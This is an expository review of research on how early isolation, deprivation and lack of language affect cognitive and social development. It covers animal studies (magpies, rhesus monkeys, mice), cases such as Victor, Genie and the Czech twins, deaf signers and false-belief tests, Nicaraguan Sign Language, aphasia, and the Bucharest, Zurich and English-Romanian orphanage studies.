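Results from young birds suggest that growing up in a large group itself affects cognitive performance. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025), group size did not predict performance 100 or 200 days after the birds left the nest, but it did at 300 days. If birds in large groups had just inherited better brains, the difference might have appeared earlier, although genes can also act late. The number of birds whose calls a fledgling answered predicted its performance better than group size did.

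Not all social contact is associated with better cognitive performance. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024), birds that had aggressive encounters with more members of their group did worse, though birds that were frequent targets of aggression did better. A 2026 study, *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, found no relation between performance and contact with birds outside the group. None of these magpies lived alone, and the smallest group had three birds, so the studies compare only different amounts of company. Researchers also did not assign the birds to groups, and large groups may differ from small ones in ways nobody recorded.

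### Monkeys that grew up alone

In the 1960s the American psychologist Harry Harlow took rhesus monkeys a few hours after birth and raised them in complete isolation for 3, 6 or 12 months, according to McGill University's *History Module*. The best-known report is Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow's *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965). Monkeys in total isolation could not see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. Harlow also used partial isolation, in which infants could see, hear and smell other monkeys from their cages but not touch them.

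*Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* (Zhang, 2017) reviews what became of such monkeys. Total and partial isolates had the same kinds of problems, though partial isolation tended to do less harm. They rocked, clutched themselves and sometimes bit themselves. They played little or not at all and failed to retreat when an aggressive animal threatened them. As adults, some attacked helpless infants, and others attacked dominant males, which was close to suicidal. Males tried to mate but mounted in the wrong position.

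In *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, Arling and Harlow (1967) found that females that had grown up without their own mothers or early contact with other young monkeys were clearly deficient in basic maternal behaviour, confirming an experiment from 1964. These mothers were far more likely than others to neglect or abuse their infants.

The experiments recorded only what these mothers did, so they do not establish that the mothers lacked empathy. A mother might attack an infant because she does not care about it, because she is terrified of it, or because she has never learned what a clinging infant is. The infant suffers in each case, so the distinction matters little for judging social competence, but it matters a good deal for identifying which capacity depended on company.

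### What isolation does to learning

The same monkeys did surprisingly well on simple learning tests. *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning* (Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz, 1973) compared partial isolates with monkeys from enriched environments. The isolates did as well as the enriched monkeys at learning which of two objects hid a reward, and at remembering a reward's location after a delay. They did worse only on complex oddity problems, in which the monkey must pick the object that differs from the rest.

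Later tests found more deficits, again in particular tasks. Sanchez and colleagues (1998), in *Differential rearing affects corpus callosum size and cognitive function of rhesus monkeys*, compared nine males that lived singly in a nursery from 2 to 12 months of age with eleven that lived in a large social enclosure. The nursery monkeys were normal at simple discrimination. They took longer to learn a task in which a monkey sees an object and must then choose a different one, but once they had learned it, they remembered as well as the others after delays of two or ten minutes. They were also worse at reversal learning when the reward switched from one object to another, but not when it switched from one location to another. Their corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two halves of the brain, was smaller, and its size correlated with their scores.

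Isolated animals of other species have similar trouble with reversals. *Effects of Degree and Timing of Social Housing on Reversal Learning*, a 2015 study of dairy calves, cites earlier work in which calves housed singly from birth made more reversal errors than calves housed in pairs, and notes that rodents isolated after weaning have the same difficulty. The paired calves had one companion rather than an enclosure full of things to do, so company is a more likely explanation here than it is for the monkeys. Reversal learning measures how readily an animal gives up a rule that has stopped working, so a lasting weakness in it would make the animal less reliable as well as worse at solving problems.

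Fear may account for some of these errors. In Gluck and colleagues' study, monkeys from enriched environments did better when tested at home than in an adjoining room. If a change of room can lower the scores of monkeys raised in good conditions, a badly frightened isolate may fail a test it could otherwise pass. A bare cage also deprives an animal of more than company. Humphrey kept a monkey called Helen in a small laboratory cage for years after surgeons had removed her visual cortex, and she showed no sign of seeing in three dimensions. Within a few weeks of starting walks in a field, she had recovered almost perfect spatial vision.

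The clearest way to distinguish social damage from a general loss of learning is to give the same animals a task they can do alone and a version that needs a partner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Oligodendrocyte Egr2 Mediates the Beneficial Effect of Resocialization on the Social Ability*, comparing twelve mice that had lived alone for the seven weeks since weaning with twelve that had lived in groups of four. Each thirsty mouse first learned by itself to stand on a switch to get water, and the isolated mice learned this as well as the others. When two mice then had to work the switches together, the isolated mice took longer to begin drinking together, and drank together less often and for less time.

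The solo task was easy, however, and isolated mice do worse on harder ones. Makinodan, Rosen and colleagues (2012), in *A critical period for social experience-dependent oligodendrocyte maturation and myelination*, isolated mice for two weeks after weaning, from day 21 to day 35. These mice were less sociable and had poorer working memory, tested by requiring them to choose the place they had not just visited. The myelin in their prefrontal cortex, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres, was also thinner.

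*Development of visual-stimulus reversal learning-memory in mice is dependent on social interaction*, a 2026 paper, concludes that social contact also affects how reversal learning develops in adolescent mice. The isolated mice lived alone from about five to eight weeks of age. But six-week-old mice made fewer errors on one of the reversals than seven-week-olds, so this skill does not improve steadily during normal development, and a change in how it develops is not necessarily an impairment.

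### Whether company repairs the damage

The effects of isolation depend on age. The review *Adaptive myelination from fish to man* reports that the effects in the 2012 experiment appeared when the animals were isolated during their fourth and fifth weeks of life, but not when isolation began after the sixth. This suggests a critical period, though not an absolute one, because another team found thinner prefrontal myelin in mice isolated for eight weeks as adults.

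Whether later company helps depends on the companions. Makinodan, Ikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the mode of re-socialization after juvenile social isolation*, isolated mice for the same two weeks and then housed them in fours until day 65. Mice that joined three normally raised littermates ended up with normal myelin and sociability, while those that joined three other former isolates recovered neither. The groups had 12 to 16 mice for the sociability test but only three for the myelin measurement, and the experiment did not test working memory.

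Zhang, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in mice that spent three weeks alone and then four weeks with companions, including on the cooperative water task. The twelve mice that lived with other isolates came from only three cages, so they count as fewer than twelve independent cases. But the team also altered the companions' levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. Isolates recovered less well with normal companions that received daily injections of the hormone, and became more sociable with previously isolated companions that received a drug to lower it. Companions therefore seem to help a mouse recover when they are calm.

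Monkeys can also partly recover. Earlier treatments, such as showing isolates photographs of other monkeys or shocking them for failing to approach others, had achieved little. Harlow and Stephen Suomi had more success in 1971 when they housed isolates with younger, normally raised monkeys, which clung to them and did not attack. Brain differences may last longer. In Sanchez and colleagues' monkeys, the corpus callosum was still smaller after six months in a peer group.

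The mouse experiments also suggest how company affects the brain. In the 2012 work, deleting a single receptor, ErbB3, from the cells that make myelin produced the same thin myelin and behavioural problems as isolation did. Company therefore appears to act partly through a chemical signal. This dependence is causal, so a treatment that supplied the signal some other way might partly substitute for company.

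Neuroscientists call development experience-expectant when it relies on input that the species' normal environment has always supplied. Newborn mice and monkeys have always had a mother, and usually other young animals, around them, so their brains could evolve to rely on that company. Octopus brains develop without maternal care, which hatchlings have never had.

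## Children who grew up without company or without language

Nearly all human infants, like young monkeys, grow up with company, and nearly all have people talking around them. A few children have had hardly any of either, because they lived wild or adults shut them away. Their cases are hard to interpret, since the same circumstances usually left them starved, frightened or injured too. Deaf children in hearing families provide better evidence, because most have affection, food and playmates but little language they can perceive.

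### Victor and Genie

In January 1800 a boy of about twelve who did not speak came out of the woods in Aveyron, in southern France. People in the region had seen him living wild for two years or more. Philippe Pinel, a leading psychiatrist, examined him in Paris and judged him an incurable idiot. Jean Itard, a young physician at the city's institute for the deaf, thought the boy merely lacked education. Itard named him Victor and taught him for about five years, while a housekeeper, Madame Guérin, looked after him.

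Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806 describe limited progress. Victor learned to fetch an object from another room when he saw its written name. At first he took each word to name one particular object, so that only the book he had learned with counted as a book. Later he applied words too widely, and eventually he used many correctly. But he never spoke beyond a few sounds, such as *lait* (milk), and Itard gave up trying to teach him speech.

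Itard also recorded some of Victor's social behaviour. One of Victor's jobs was to lay the table, and after Madame Guérin's husband died he set the dead man's place as usual. She broke down, and he put the setting back in the cupboard and never laid it again. This looks like empathic concern, although he might have done the same if he simply disliked scenes. On another occasion, Itard tested whether Victor had a sense of justice by punishing him for work he had done correctly. Victor usually submitted to punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand, which delighted Itard. Victor was certainly protesting, but perhaps only against a broken routine.

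Social workers in Los Angeles County learned of Genie (a pseudonym) in 1970, when she was 13. Since she was about 20 months old, her father had kept her alone in a bedroom, tied to a child's toilet seat by day and shut in a covered cot at night. He beat her when she made a noise and did not let the family talk to her. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for several years, described her progress in *Genie* (1977). Genie learned hundreds of words and combined them in phrases such as "Applesauce buy store", but she never mastered ordinary grammar. She was much better at some visual tasks, such as recognising a whole picture from fragments.

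Neither case shows what isolation does by itself, though writers on AI have drawn lessons from Victor's. Victor had a long scar across his throat, so someone may have tried to kill him, and his parents may have abandoned him because he was already disabled. The psychologist Uta Frith thinks he was probably autistic. Before Genie's father confined her, a doctor suspected that she was intellectually disabled. Recordings of her brain activity during sleep were abnormal. Curtiss rejected the diagnosis of intellectual disability because Genie's mental age rose by about a year for every year after her release. Genie was also malnourished, and she lost much of her speech after abuse in a later foster home.

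A bad outcome has so many possible causes that it is weak evidence about any one of them. A good outcome is more informative because it shows that a child can recover from all of them together.

### The Czech twins

*Severe Deprivation in Twins* (Koluchova, 1972) describes identical twin boys from Czechoslovakia whose mother died soon after their birth in 1960. They spent their first 11 months in a children's home, where records show they developed normally. Their father then remarried, and after a further stay in a home they went to live with him and their stepmother. For the next five and a half years, their stepmother kept them in an unheated closet and often locked them in the cellar. She beat them and forbade the other four children to speak to them. Their only toys were a few building bricks.

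In August 1967 the father asked a doctor to certify that one of the boys was unfit for school. The boy was almost seven but looked three and could hardly walk. When the authorities removed the twins that December, both had acute rickets. They communicated with each other mostly by gesture and could not answer questions, even some they evidently understood. Moving toys and television terrified them. They did not understand what pictures represented until psychologists had repeatedly shown them pictures the same size and colour as the real objects. Their mental age was about 3 when they were 7 years and 3 months old.

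In the 15 months from June 1968 their mental age rose by three years. In July 1969 they went to live with two unmarried sisters, and a deep attachment formed. They entered a special school that September and an ordinary one a year later, with classmates three years younger. Koluchova's test scores cover this period:

| Age | Twin P: verbal, performance, full-scale IQ | Twin J: verbal, performance, full-scale IQ |
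|---|---|---|
| 8 years 4 months | 80, 83, 80 | 69, 80, 72 |
| 9 years | 84, 83, 82 | 75, 76, 73 |
| 10 years | 97, 85, 91 | 94, 86, 89 |
| 11 years | 97, 93, 95 | 96, 90, 93 |

The average IQ at any age is 100, so both boys were close to normal by 11. Their verbal scores rose most, and the largest gain came in their first year with the sisters and at school. Once they could talk well enough, the twins described their years in the closet, and their account matched the facts from the trial. They had evidently formed lasting memories when they had very little speech.

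Koluchova died in 2021. In the obituary *Jarmila Koluchová*, Plháková (2022) reports that both men have stable families, with children and grandchildren. This information comes from Koluchova's daughter, who is still occasionally in touch with them, rather than from any test. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a lasting inability to live with other people.

Koluchova thought the twins had withstood their treatment better than a single child could have, because they had each other. She based this on published cases of children who had suffered worse effects from shorter isolation. Those children may have differed from the twins in many other ways, so the explanation is plausible but uncertain. Besides their companionship, the twins had a fairly ordinary first year, heard some speech and got out at seven rather than thirteen. If their companionship did protect them, it protected their ability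 to recover but did not replace a normal upbringing, since after more than five years together they still had a mental age of about 3.

### What a false-belief test measures

Research on deaf children has concentrated on cognitive empathy, particularly the understanding that someone else can be mistaken. In the usual test, a doll called Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the ball to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what the child knows. Anne has to move the ball because otherwise the child could answer correctly without thinking about what Sally believes.

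Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief test for children in 1983, using a story about a boy called Maxi and some chocolate. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, reports that none of the children aged 3 to 4 passed reliably, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9. Even infants may have some grasp of false belief. *False belief understanding in deaf children* (2024) cites experiments in which children under two seem to look where a mistaken person will search, though psychologists dispute what this means.

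The test does not measure affective empathy or empathic concern. Someone could fail it and still comfort a crying friend.

### Deaf children in hearing families

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom know a sign language when the child is born. Many of these children become late signers, who first learn to sign outside the family, usually at school. Native signers learn from deaf relatives at home, at the age when hearing children learn to speak. In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal found that 65% of deaf children aged 8 to 13 from hearing families failed a version of the Sally test.

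Because these children might only have had trouble following the story, Woolfe, Want and Siegal (2002), in *Signposts to Development*, used pictures that needed very little language, with a deaf native signer as the experimenter. In one picture a boy is fishing, and a flap of reeds hides the end of his line. The child lifts the flap and finds an old boot, then has to choose the picture that belongs in the boy's empty thought bubble, which is a fish.

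Each child was tested on two false-belief pictures. Native signers, who were about 6 years old on average, scored 1.42 out of 2. Late signers were almost 7 but scored 0.34, about the same as hearing three-year-olds. Woolfe and colleagues then compared 12 children from each group with similar signing skills and spatial ability, and the difference was larger, with native signers scoring 1.58 and late signers 0.17.

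Woolfe and colleagues concluded that the late signers had missed early conversations about what people think. Another possible explanation is that the late signers had not mastered sentences such as "Sally thinks that the ball is in the basket." That sentence can be true when the ball is in the box, so a child who masters such sentences has a way of representing a false belief. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025), deaf children's understanding of these sentences predicts their success on false-belief tests, as does their vocabulary. The signing test that Woolfe and colleagues used to match the groups covered negation, number and spatial relations, among other things, but not sentences of this kind, so they did not rule out the grammatical explanation.

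Deafness itself is not the cause in either explanation. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 papers. Of the 88 that compared deaf with hearing people, 57 found that the deaf participants did worse. Many of the other 31 studied children with deaf parents or early cochlear implants, who did as well as hearing children. Martín's team rated almost half of the 97 papers as having a high risk of bias, often because they gave too little information about the participants. The review also describes research in which hearing mothers used fewer words such as "think" and "know" with deaf children than other mothers did with hearing children.

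Late signers may catch up on the simpler tests. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) studied children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 who were first exposed to it after a delay of up to seven years. The length of the delay did not clearly affect their answers about false beliefs. It did affect their answers about moral judgement when the researchers told the stories in sign. Late signers got 70% of these questions right, and native signers got 91%. The two groups scored about the same on a version with little language, so the late signers may have had trouble with complicated stories rather than with morality.

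Richardson and colleagues also scanned the children's brains. In older children and adults, a region above and behind the right ear responds more to stories about people's thoughts than to other social information. In the late signers, this region was less selective, as it is in younger children. This suggests that early language affects how children come to think about minds, not only how well they follow the test.

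### A new language in Nicaragua

Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that this changed with a school in Managua, which opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983. The first pupils arrived with the gestures they used at home and together developed a simple sign language. Younger children learned it from them and made it richer, adding signs for mental states. The older signers therefore had years of contact with family and deaf friends, but a less developed language.

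Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared the two cohorts in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*. Scientific American describes their test as a series of pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, then one boy leaves and the other moves the toy. The participant has to choose whether the last picture should show the first boy looking under the bed or in the new place. The researchers also showed short videos and noted whether the signers described what the characters thought or knew.

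Only people who used such signs passed the test, and all of them belonged to the younger cohort. *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* (Tager-Flusberg, 2011) recounts that the researchers tested most of the same people again two years later. By then, many of the older signers had learned mental-state signs from younger ones, and they now passed. This improvement within the same individuals is the strongest part of the evidence, because a difference between the cohorts could have had other causes. Language may also help with spatial skills, since National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* reports that signers' spatial skills improved as the language developed.

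Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning a language helps develop a mature theory of mind, beyond the effect of social experience. But the older signers learned their new signs by talking with people who used them, so they also gained a new kind of social experience. The study shows that their earlier company had not been enough to develop a mature theory of mind, but it cannot show whether the new words or the conversations helped.

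Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 people on Nicaragua's Atlantic coast with a version of the fishing pictures. Ten of the 11 who had first encountered the sign language by age 10 passed, compared with 4 of the 11 who encountered it later. All 22 also retold a silent cartoon in which a man finds money that a rich woman has dropped and argues with himself about returning it. Five fluent signers had all mentioned the same eight mental states, including doubt, desire and deception. The early learners mentioned an average of 6.5 of these and the late learners 5.6, which is not a significant difference.

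One person who first encountered the language at 33 failed the false-belief test but described seven of the eight, so a person could fail the test and still be aware of a moral conflict. But those who failed tended to leave out the woman's ignorance of her loss and a beggar's deception, both of which involve someone not knowing the truth.

### Adults who never had a language

Other deaf Nicaraguans never reached the school or its community. They communicate with their hearing families in homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person invents. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four of these homesigners, aged 26 to 35. The four had friends and neighbours and showed no sign of social impairment. They could report what the experimenter saw from the other side of a table and how an object looked from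 there.

The researchers taught the false-belief task by experience instead of explaining it:

1. The participant chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and always chose four.
2. On trying one of the four, the participant discovered that it was fake, and now preferred the plate with two.
3. A second person came in who had apparently never seen the plates. The participant earned money for correctly predicting which plate this person would choose.

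All four homesigners predicted the plate with two cookies, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes. They made the same kind of mistake about a matchbox that contained a key. But only three of six signers from the older Managua cohort passed the cookie test, as did four of eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. Those eight worked on farms or made and sold food, and they had used a full language all their lives. It is hard to believe that half of them did not know people can be mistaken, so the test must be difficult for some other reason too. The sample is tiny. Seven of the 18 participants passed, and if language had no effect on which seven, all four homesigners would still fail about one time in nine.

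In a study of 35 deaf young people in Peru, language experience predicted success on one measure of false belief but not on another (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*). Begby argues that failing such tests does not show impaired social understanding, because language-delayed deaf people carry on everyday activities that plainly require them to understand each other. He is right about social life in general, since Morgan and Kegl, who had lived among their participants, saw both those who failed and those who passed talking daily about their beliefs and desires. But a person can manage most of social life and still be slow to foresee a mistake that someone else will make because of a false belief.

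The best-known adult without a language is Ildefonso, whom Susan Schaller described in *A Man Without Words* (1991). Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met him in a Los Angeles classroom when he was 27. He was deaf from birth and had grown up in Mexico, where nobody had taught him a language. When she signed to him, he copied her signs. After days of this, she turned away and taught the sign for "cat" to an imaginary pupil. Eventually Ildefonso understood that the sign stood for the animal. He demanded the names of other things in the room and then wept.

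Ildefonso had supported himself before he met Schaller, and he had friends, also without a language, who told each other stories in mime. He could evidently think, contrary to Davidson's view that a creature without language has no beliefs. A follower of Davidson might answer that mime and homesign are already languages of a sort. But nobody tested Ildefonso's reasoning before he met Schaller, and the account comes from one observer.

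Researchers tested a woman known as Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and first encountered language at 32, when she received hearing aids. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that she learned only limited language. She did well on many visual and spatial tasks but poorly on reasoning tasks, such as putting pictures in order to tell a story.

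### Adults who lost their language

A stroke can destroy the brain's language areas in someone who has spoken for decades, causing global aphasia, the loss of most of the ability to speak, understand, read and write. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue from brain research that language and thought are separable. According to the New York Times (2024), their evidence includes the finding that people with aphasia can still do algebra, play chess and work out that if 123 becomes 321, then 456 becomes 654.

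*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could write the names of only 2 out of 60. Both could still judge whether the event in a picture was plausible. Cognitive empathy can also survive severe language loss. In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man who had lost almost all his grammar but passed false-belief tests. He cannot have needed sentences like "Sally thinks that the ball is in the basket" each time he reasoned about a belief, though he may have needed them as a child to learn how.

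On average, people with aphasia reason less well than other stroke patients. Baldo and colleagues compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. Those with aphasia scored 35% on the picture-ordering task, against 61% for the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for age, education and injury size. But their injuries were about four times as large, and adjusting for size does not account for which neighbouring areas the stroke also damaged. By the test's norms, only five of the 37 were significantly impaired at ordering pictures. More were impaired at finding the missing part of a drawing, which takes less reasoning.

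Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replies to Fedorenko's team that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory. The evidence from the patients makes it unlikely that adults need language for every thought. But the patients had all used language while they were learning to think, so this evidence cannot show what a child could learn without it.

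### Company, language and timing

Company seems to be enough for a good deal of competence, even with little language. Homesigners work, keep friends and understand other people's points of view, and Ildefonso had supported himself. None of these cases shows a child becoming competent without any company. Victor, who fed himself in the woods, came closest, but nobody knows what he had learned before he went there.

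Language appears to help most with reasoning about what others mistakenly believe, and perhaps with harder problems of other kinds. Its effect is hard to separate from that of company, because conversation is a form of company that a deaf child without an accessible language lacks. The homesigners had watched other people for about thirty years. If their failures on the cookie test are typical, watching people does not fully replace talking with them. The results from adults with aphasia suggest that once people have developed this reasoning through conversation, they can keep much of it after losing language.

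The age at which someone first learns a language seems to matter more for grammar than for reasoning about beliefs. Genie, who started at 13, and Chelsea, who started at 32, learned words but little grammar, whereas the older Nicaraguan signers learned to pass false-belief tests as adults. One of Morgan and Kegl's participants first encountered the sign language at 29, yet passed the test and described all eight of the cartoon's mental states. The twins recovered after release at seven, but they differed from Genie in health, treatment and companionship as well as age. Researchers in the Bucharest trial chose at random which children left institutions for foster homes, so such differences should largely even out.

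## Orphanage studies: a randomised trial and two long follow-ups

In 2000, tens of thousands of Romanian children still lived in state institutions, and Bucharest had almost no foster care. The American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah built a foster care network there with Romanian colleagues and tested it in a randomised trial, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. The children in the institutions lived among other people but suffered psychosocial deprivation, because each caregiver had too many children to respond to any one of them for long.

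### The Bucharest trial

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, which combines nearly 20 years of results, describes how the trial began. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with medical conditions that severely affect development, such as genetic syndromes. The remaining 136 were between 6 and 31 months old. To assign them at random, the researchers wrote each child's number on a slip of paper, with siblings on the same slip, and drew the slips from a hat. Of the children, 68 went to foster families and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution.

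The draw decided only where the children went first, because the Romanian authorities made all later decisions about them. By age 18, all but 13 of the usual-care group had moved to a family, and more than half of the foster care group had left their original foster family. The researchers still compared the children by their original assignment (intention-to-treat analysis). If they had compared children who ended up in families with those who did not, the family group might have done better just because families more readily take in and keep easy or bright children. The original groups differed only by chance. But because most of the usual-care children eventually moved to families too, the comparison probably understates how much better a family is than an institution.

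*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports results at age 18 for 95 of the children, 49 from the foster care group and 46 from the usual-care group. The researchers also tested 40 young Romanians who had never lived in an institution. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if foster care had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

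| Score at 18 | Foster care | Usual care | Never in an institution | Estimated effect of foster care | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale IQ | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 | 9.0 | 0.026 |
| Verbal comprehension | 76.4 | 65.9 | 95.0 | 11.1 | 0.003 |
| Processing speed | 79.2 | 71.9 | 95.7 | 7.8 | 0.024 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 76.8 | 71.3 | 96.0 | 6.1 | 0.128 |
| Working memory | 81.8 | 74.4 | 97.0 | 7.9 | 0.053 |

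The estimated effects differ slightly from the gaps between the averages because the statistical model accounts for participants who scored at the bottom of the scale or were too impaired to take the test. The effect on IQ has a standard error of 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points.

All four differences favour foster care, but only those in verbal comprehension and processing speed were significant. Foster care may also have helped perceptual reasoning and working memory. The estimate for working memory is slightly larger than the one for processing speed, but less precise, and a sample of 95 people is too small to show which ability gained most. The verbal advantage was less clear on a picture vocabulary test at 18. In *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, Humphreys, Machlin and colleagues (2020) report that the foster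 care group averaged 89.3 and the usual-care group 84.3, which was not a significant difference.

Intelligence tests do not measure how well someone manages everyday life. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how Megan Hare of Tulane University and colleagues assessed 93 of the participants, then almost 19, on practical skills such as self-care and getting on with other people. On average, the foster care group functioned like typical 15.2-year-olds and the usual-care group like typical 12.5-year-olds. Foster care helped most with communication and social skills, but both groups were well behind the young people who had never lived in an institution.

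Across all ages, foster care had its largest effect on symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks comfort from a caregiver. It reduced these symptoms by about 0.6 standard deviations and raised IQ by about 0.4 standard deviations. It had no significant overall effect on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

### How much of the gain came from caregiving

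The researchers filmed each child at 30 and 42 months of age with the child's preferred caregiver. They rated how sensitive and stimulating the adult was, among other things, and averaged the ratings into a score for caregiving quality. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of foster care's effect on IQ came through better caregiving.

1. Foster care raised caregiving quality by some amount, a.
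2. Among children with the same assignment, those whose caregiving score was one unit higher had an IQ at 18 that was higher by some amount, b.
3. The effect through caregiving is a × b, which came to 4.44 IQ points, or 49% of the total effect of 9.

The same calculation for attachment security gave 6.42 points, or 71%. The researchers measured attachment at 42 months by watching how the child behaved when the caregiver left the room and came back. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because they overlap, since children with better caregivers tended to be more securely attached.

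This is weaker evidence than the 9-point effect. The draw from the hat determined who went to foster care, so a is an experimental result. But nobody assigned better or worse caregivers within each group, so b is only a correlation. An alert toddler may get better care and also later do well on IQ tests. If so, part of the 49% reflects differences between the children rather than the care they received. Hare's team also found that caregiving quality at ages 12 and 16 mediated the effect on practical skills, but this has the same weakness, since a capable teenager is easier to look after.

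Foster families may also have provided better food. Humphreys and colleagues tested height, weight and head circumference as mediators and found none significant, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the foster care group grew larger than the usual-care group, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of care from those of food.

### Well-fed infants in Zurich

Infants in Zurich's institutions in the late 1950s had good food, hygiene and medical care, but the staff followed strict routines and gave them little sensitive care or stimulation. Most of the infants had arrived straight after birth, often because their mothers were unmarried or their parents were migrant workers. Migrant parents both had to work full-time to be allowed to stay in Switzerland, and many had no other childcare.

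Researchers assessed these children between 1958 and 1961. In the LifeStories project, Sand, Sticca and colleagues tested 88 of the original 387 about 60 years later and compared them with 148 people who had grown up in families in the same region. Their paper, *Effects of early institutionalization involving psychosocial deprivation on cognitive functioning* (2024), reports that the institutional group scored 0.67 standard deviations lower overall. The gap was largest in working memory (0.78) and not significant in verbal comprehension (0.19). People who had spent more than about two and a half years in an institution did worse than those who had left sooner.

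Hunger is an unlikely explanation, because the two groups did not differ significantly in birth weight, or in height or weight as adults. Schooling is also unlikely, since the institutional group averaged 13.3 years of education and the family group 13.8. The Zurich results are therefore better evidence than the Romanian ones that psychosocial deprivation can do lasting harm by itself.

The harm was moderate, though. The test is scaled so that the average for any age group is 10. The people who had started life in institutions scored 9.9, about average for their age, while their neighbours in the family group scored 11.1.

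Since nobody assigned these children at random, some of the gap may come from their families. The researchers adjusted for sex, birth weight and nationality, but not for the parents' own abilities. Everyone in the family group was Swiss, but about half of the institutional group was foreign. Within the institutional group, the Swiss tended to score lower than the foreigners, though the difference in the overall score was small and might be due to chance. Perhaps the migrants' children were in institutions mainly because of the work rules, while more of the Swiss children came from families with other difficulties.

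### Romanian children in British families

After Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from Romanian institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children who had arrived in Britain by the age of 43 months, along with 52 children adopted within Britain who had not been deprived. The Romanian institutions of the 1980s were much worse than those in Zurich. Most of the children had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any personal care.

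*Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) reports on the children up to their early twenties. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures. Those who had spent longer had more symptoms of autism, inattention and overactivity at every age from 6 to adulthood. They were also more likely to be too friendly with strangers and unaware of social boundaries. In early adulthood, emotional problems became much more common in this group, and 36% were unemployed, compared with 14% of the British adoptees. But about a fifth of the group had none of the measured problems at any age.

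The six-month threshold is hard to interpret. Of the 67 children in the under-six-months group, 21 had come directly from their own homes, so the group's good results do not show that a few months in an institution are harmless. Almost all the others had entered as newborns, so the children who stayed longer were also older when they left. The threshold could therefore mean that infants can recover from about six months of deprivation at any age, or that responsive care matters most after the age of six months. The second explanation fits the age at which infants normally form attachments to particular caregivers, which Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019) put at 7 to 9 months in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*. The Zurich cohort cannot distinguish between these explanations because only seven of its children are known to have left within six months.

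### Whether the adoptees caught up

Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported that the adoptees' intelligence recovered. At ages 6 and 11, children who had spent more than six months in an institution were much more likely than British adoptees to have an IQ below 80. By early adulthood the difference was no longer significant.

Two later papers on adults from the same study give a less hopeful picture. In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* (2020), Mackes, Golm and colleagues found that the Romanian adoptees' IQ was still about 11 points lower than the British adoptees'. In *The impact of childhood deprivation on adult neuropsychological functioning*, Golm, Sarkar and colleagues tested 70 Romanian and 22 British adoptees. The Romanian group did worse in every area tested, including decision-making and remembering to do something later. They were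 also worse at recognising emotions in faces, which is part of cognitive empathy.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure recovery. *Even short periods of childhood deprivation can cause lasting neurological changes* (Rigg, 2021) reports Golm's team's explanation that they compared IQ scores directly, whereas the earlier analysis counted people below a cut-off. Someone whose IQ rises from 75 to 85 no longer counts as impaired but is still well below average. The samples also differed, as Golm's team tested only about half of the original participants. They excluded one British adoptee with an IQ below 60, which would have raised the small comparison group's average by a couple of points.

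The results are consistent with partial recovery. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox distinguish a critical period, after which a missing experience does permanent damage, from a sensitive period, after which recovery is difficult and may be incomplete. The adoptees' intelligence results fit a sensitive period better, but their social and attention problems show much less sign of recovery.

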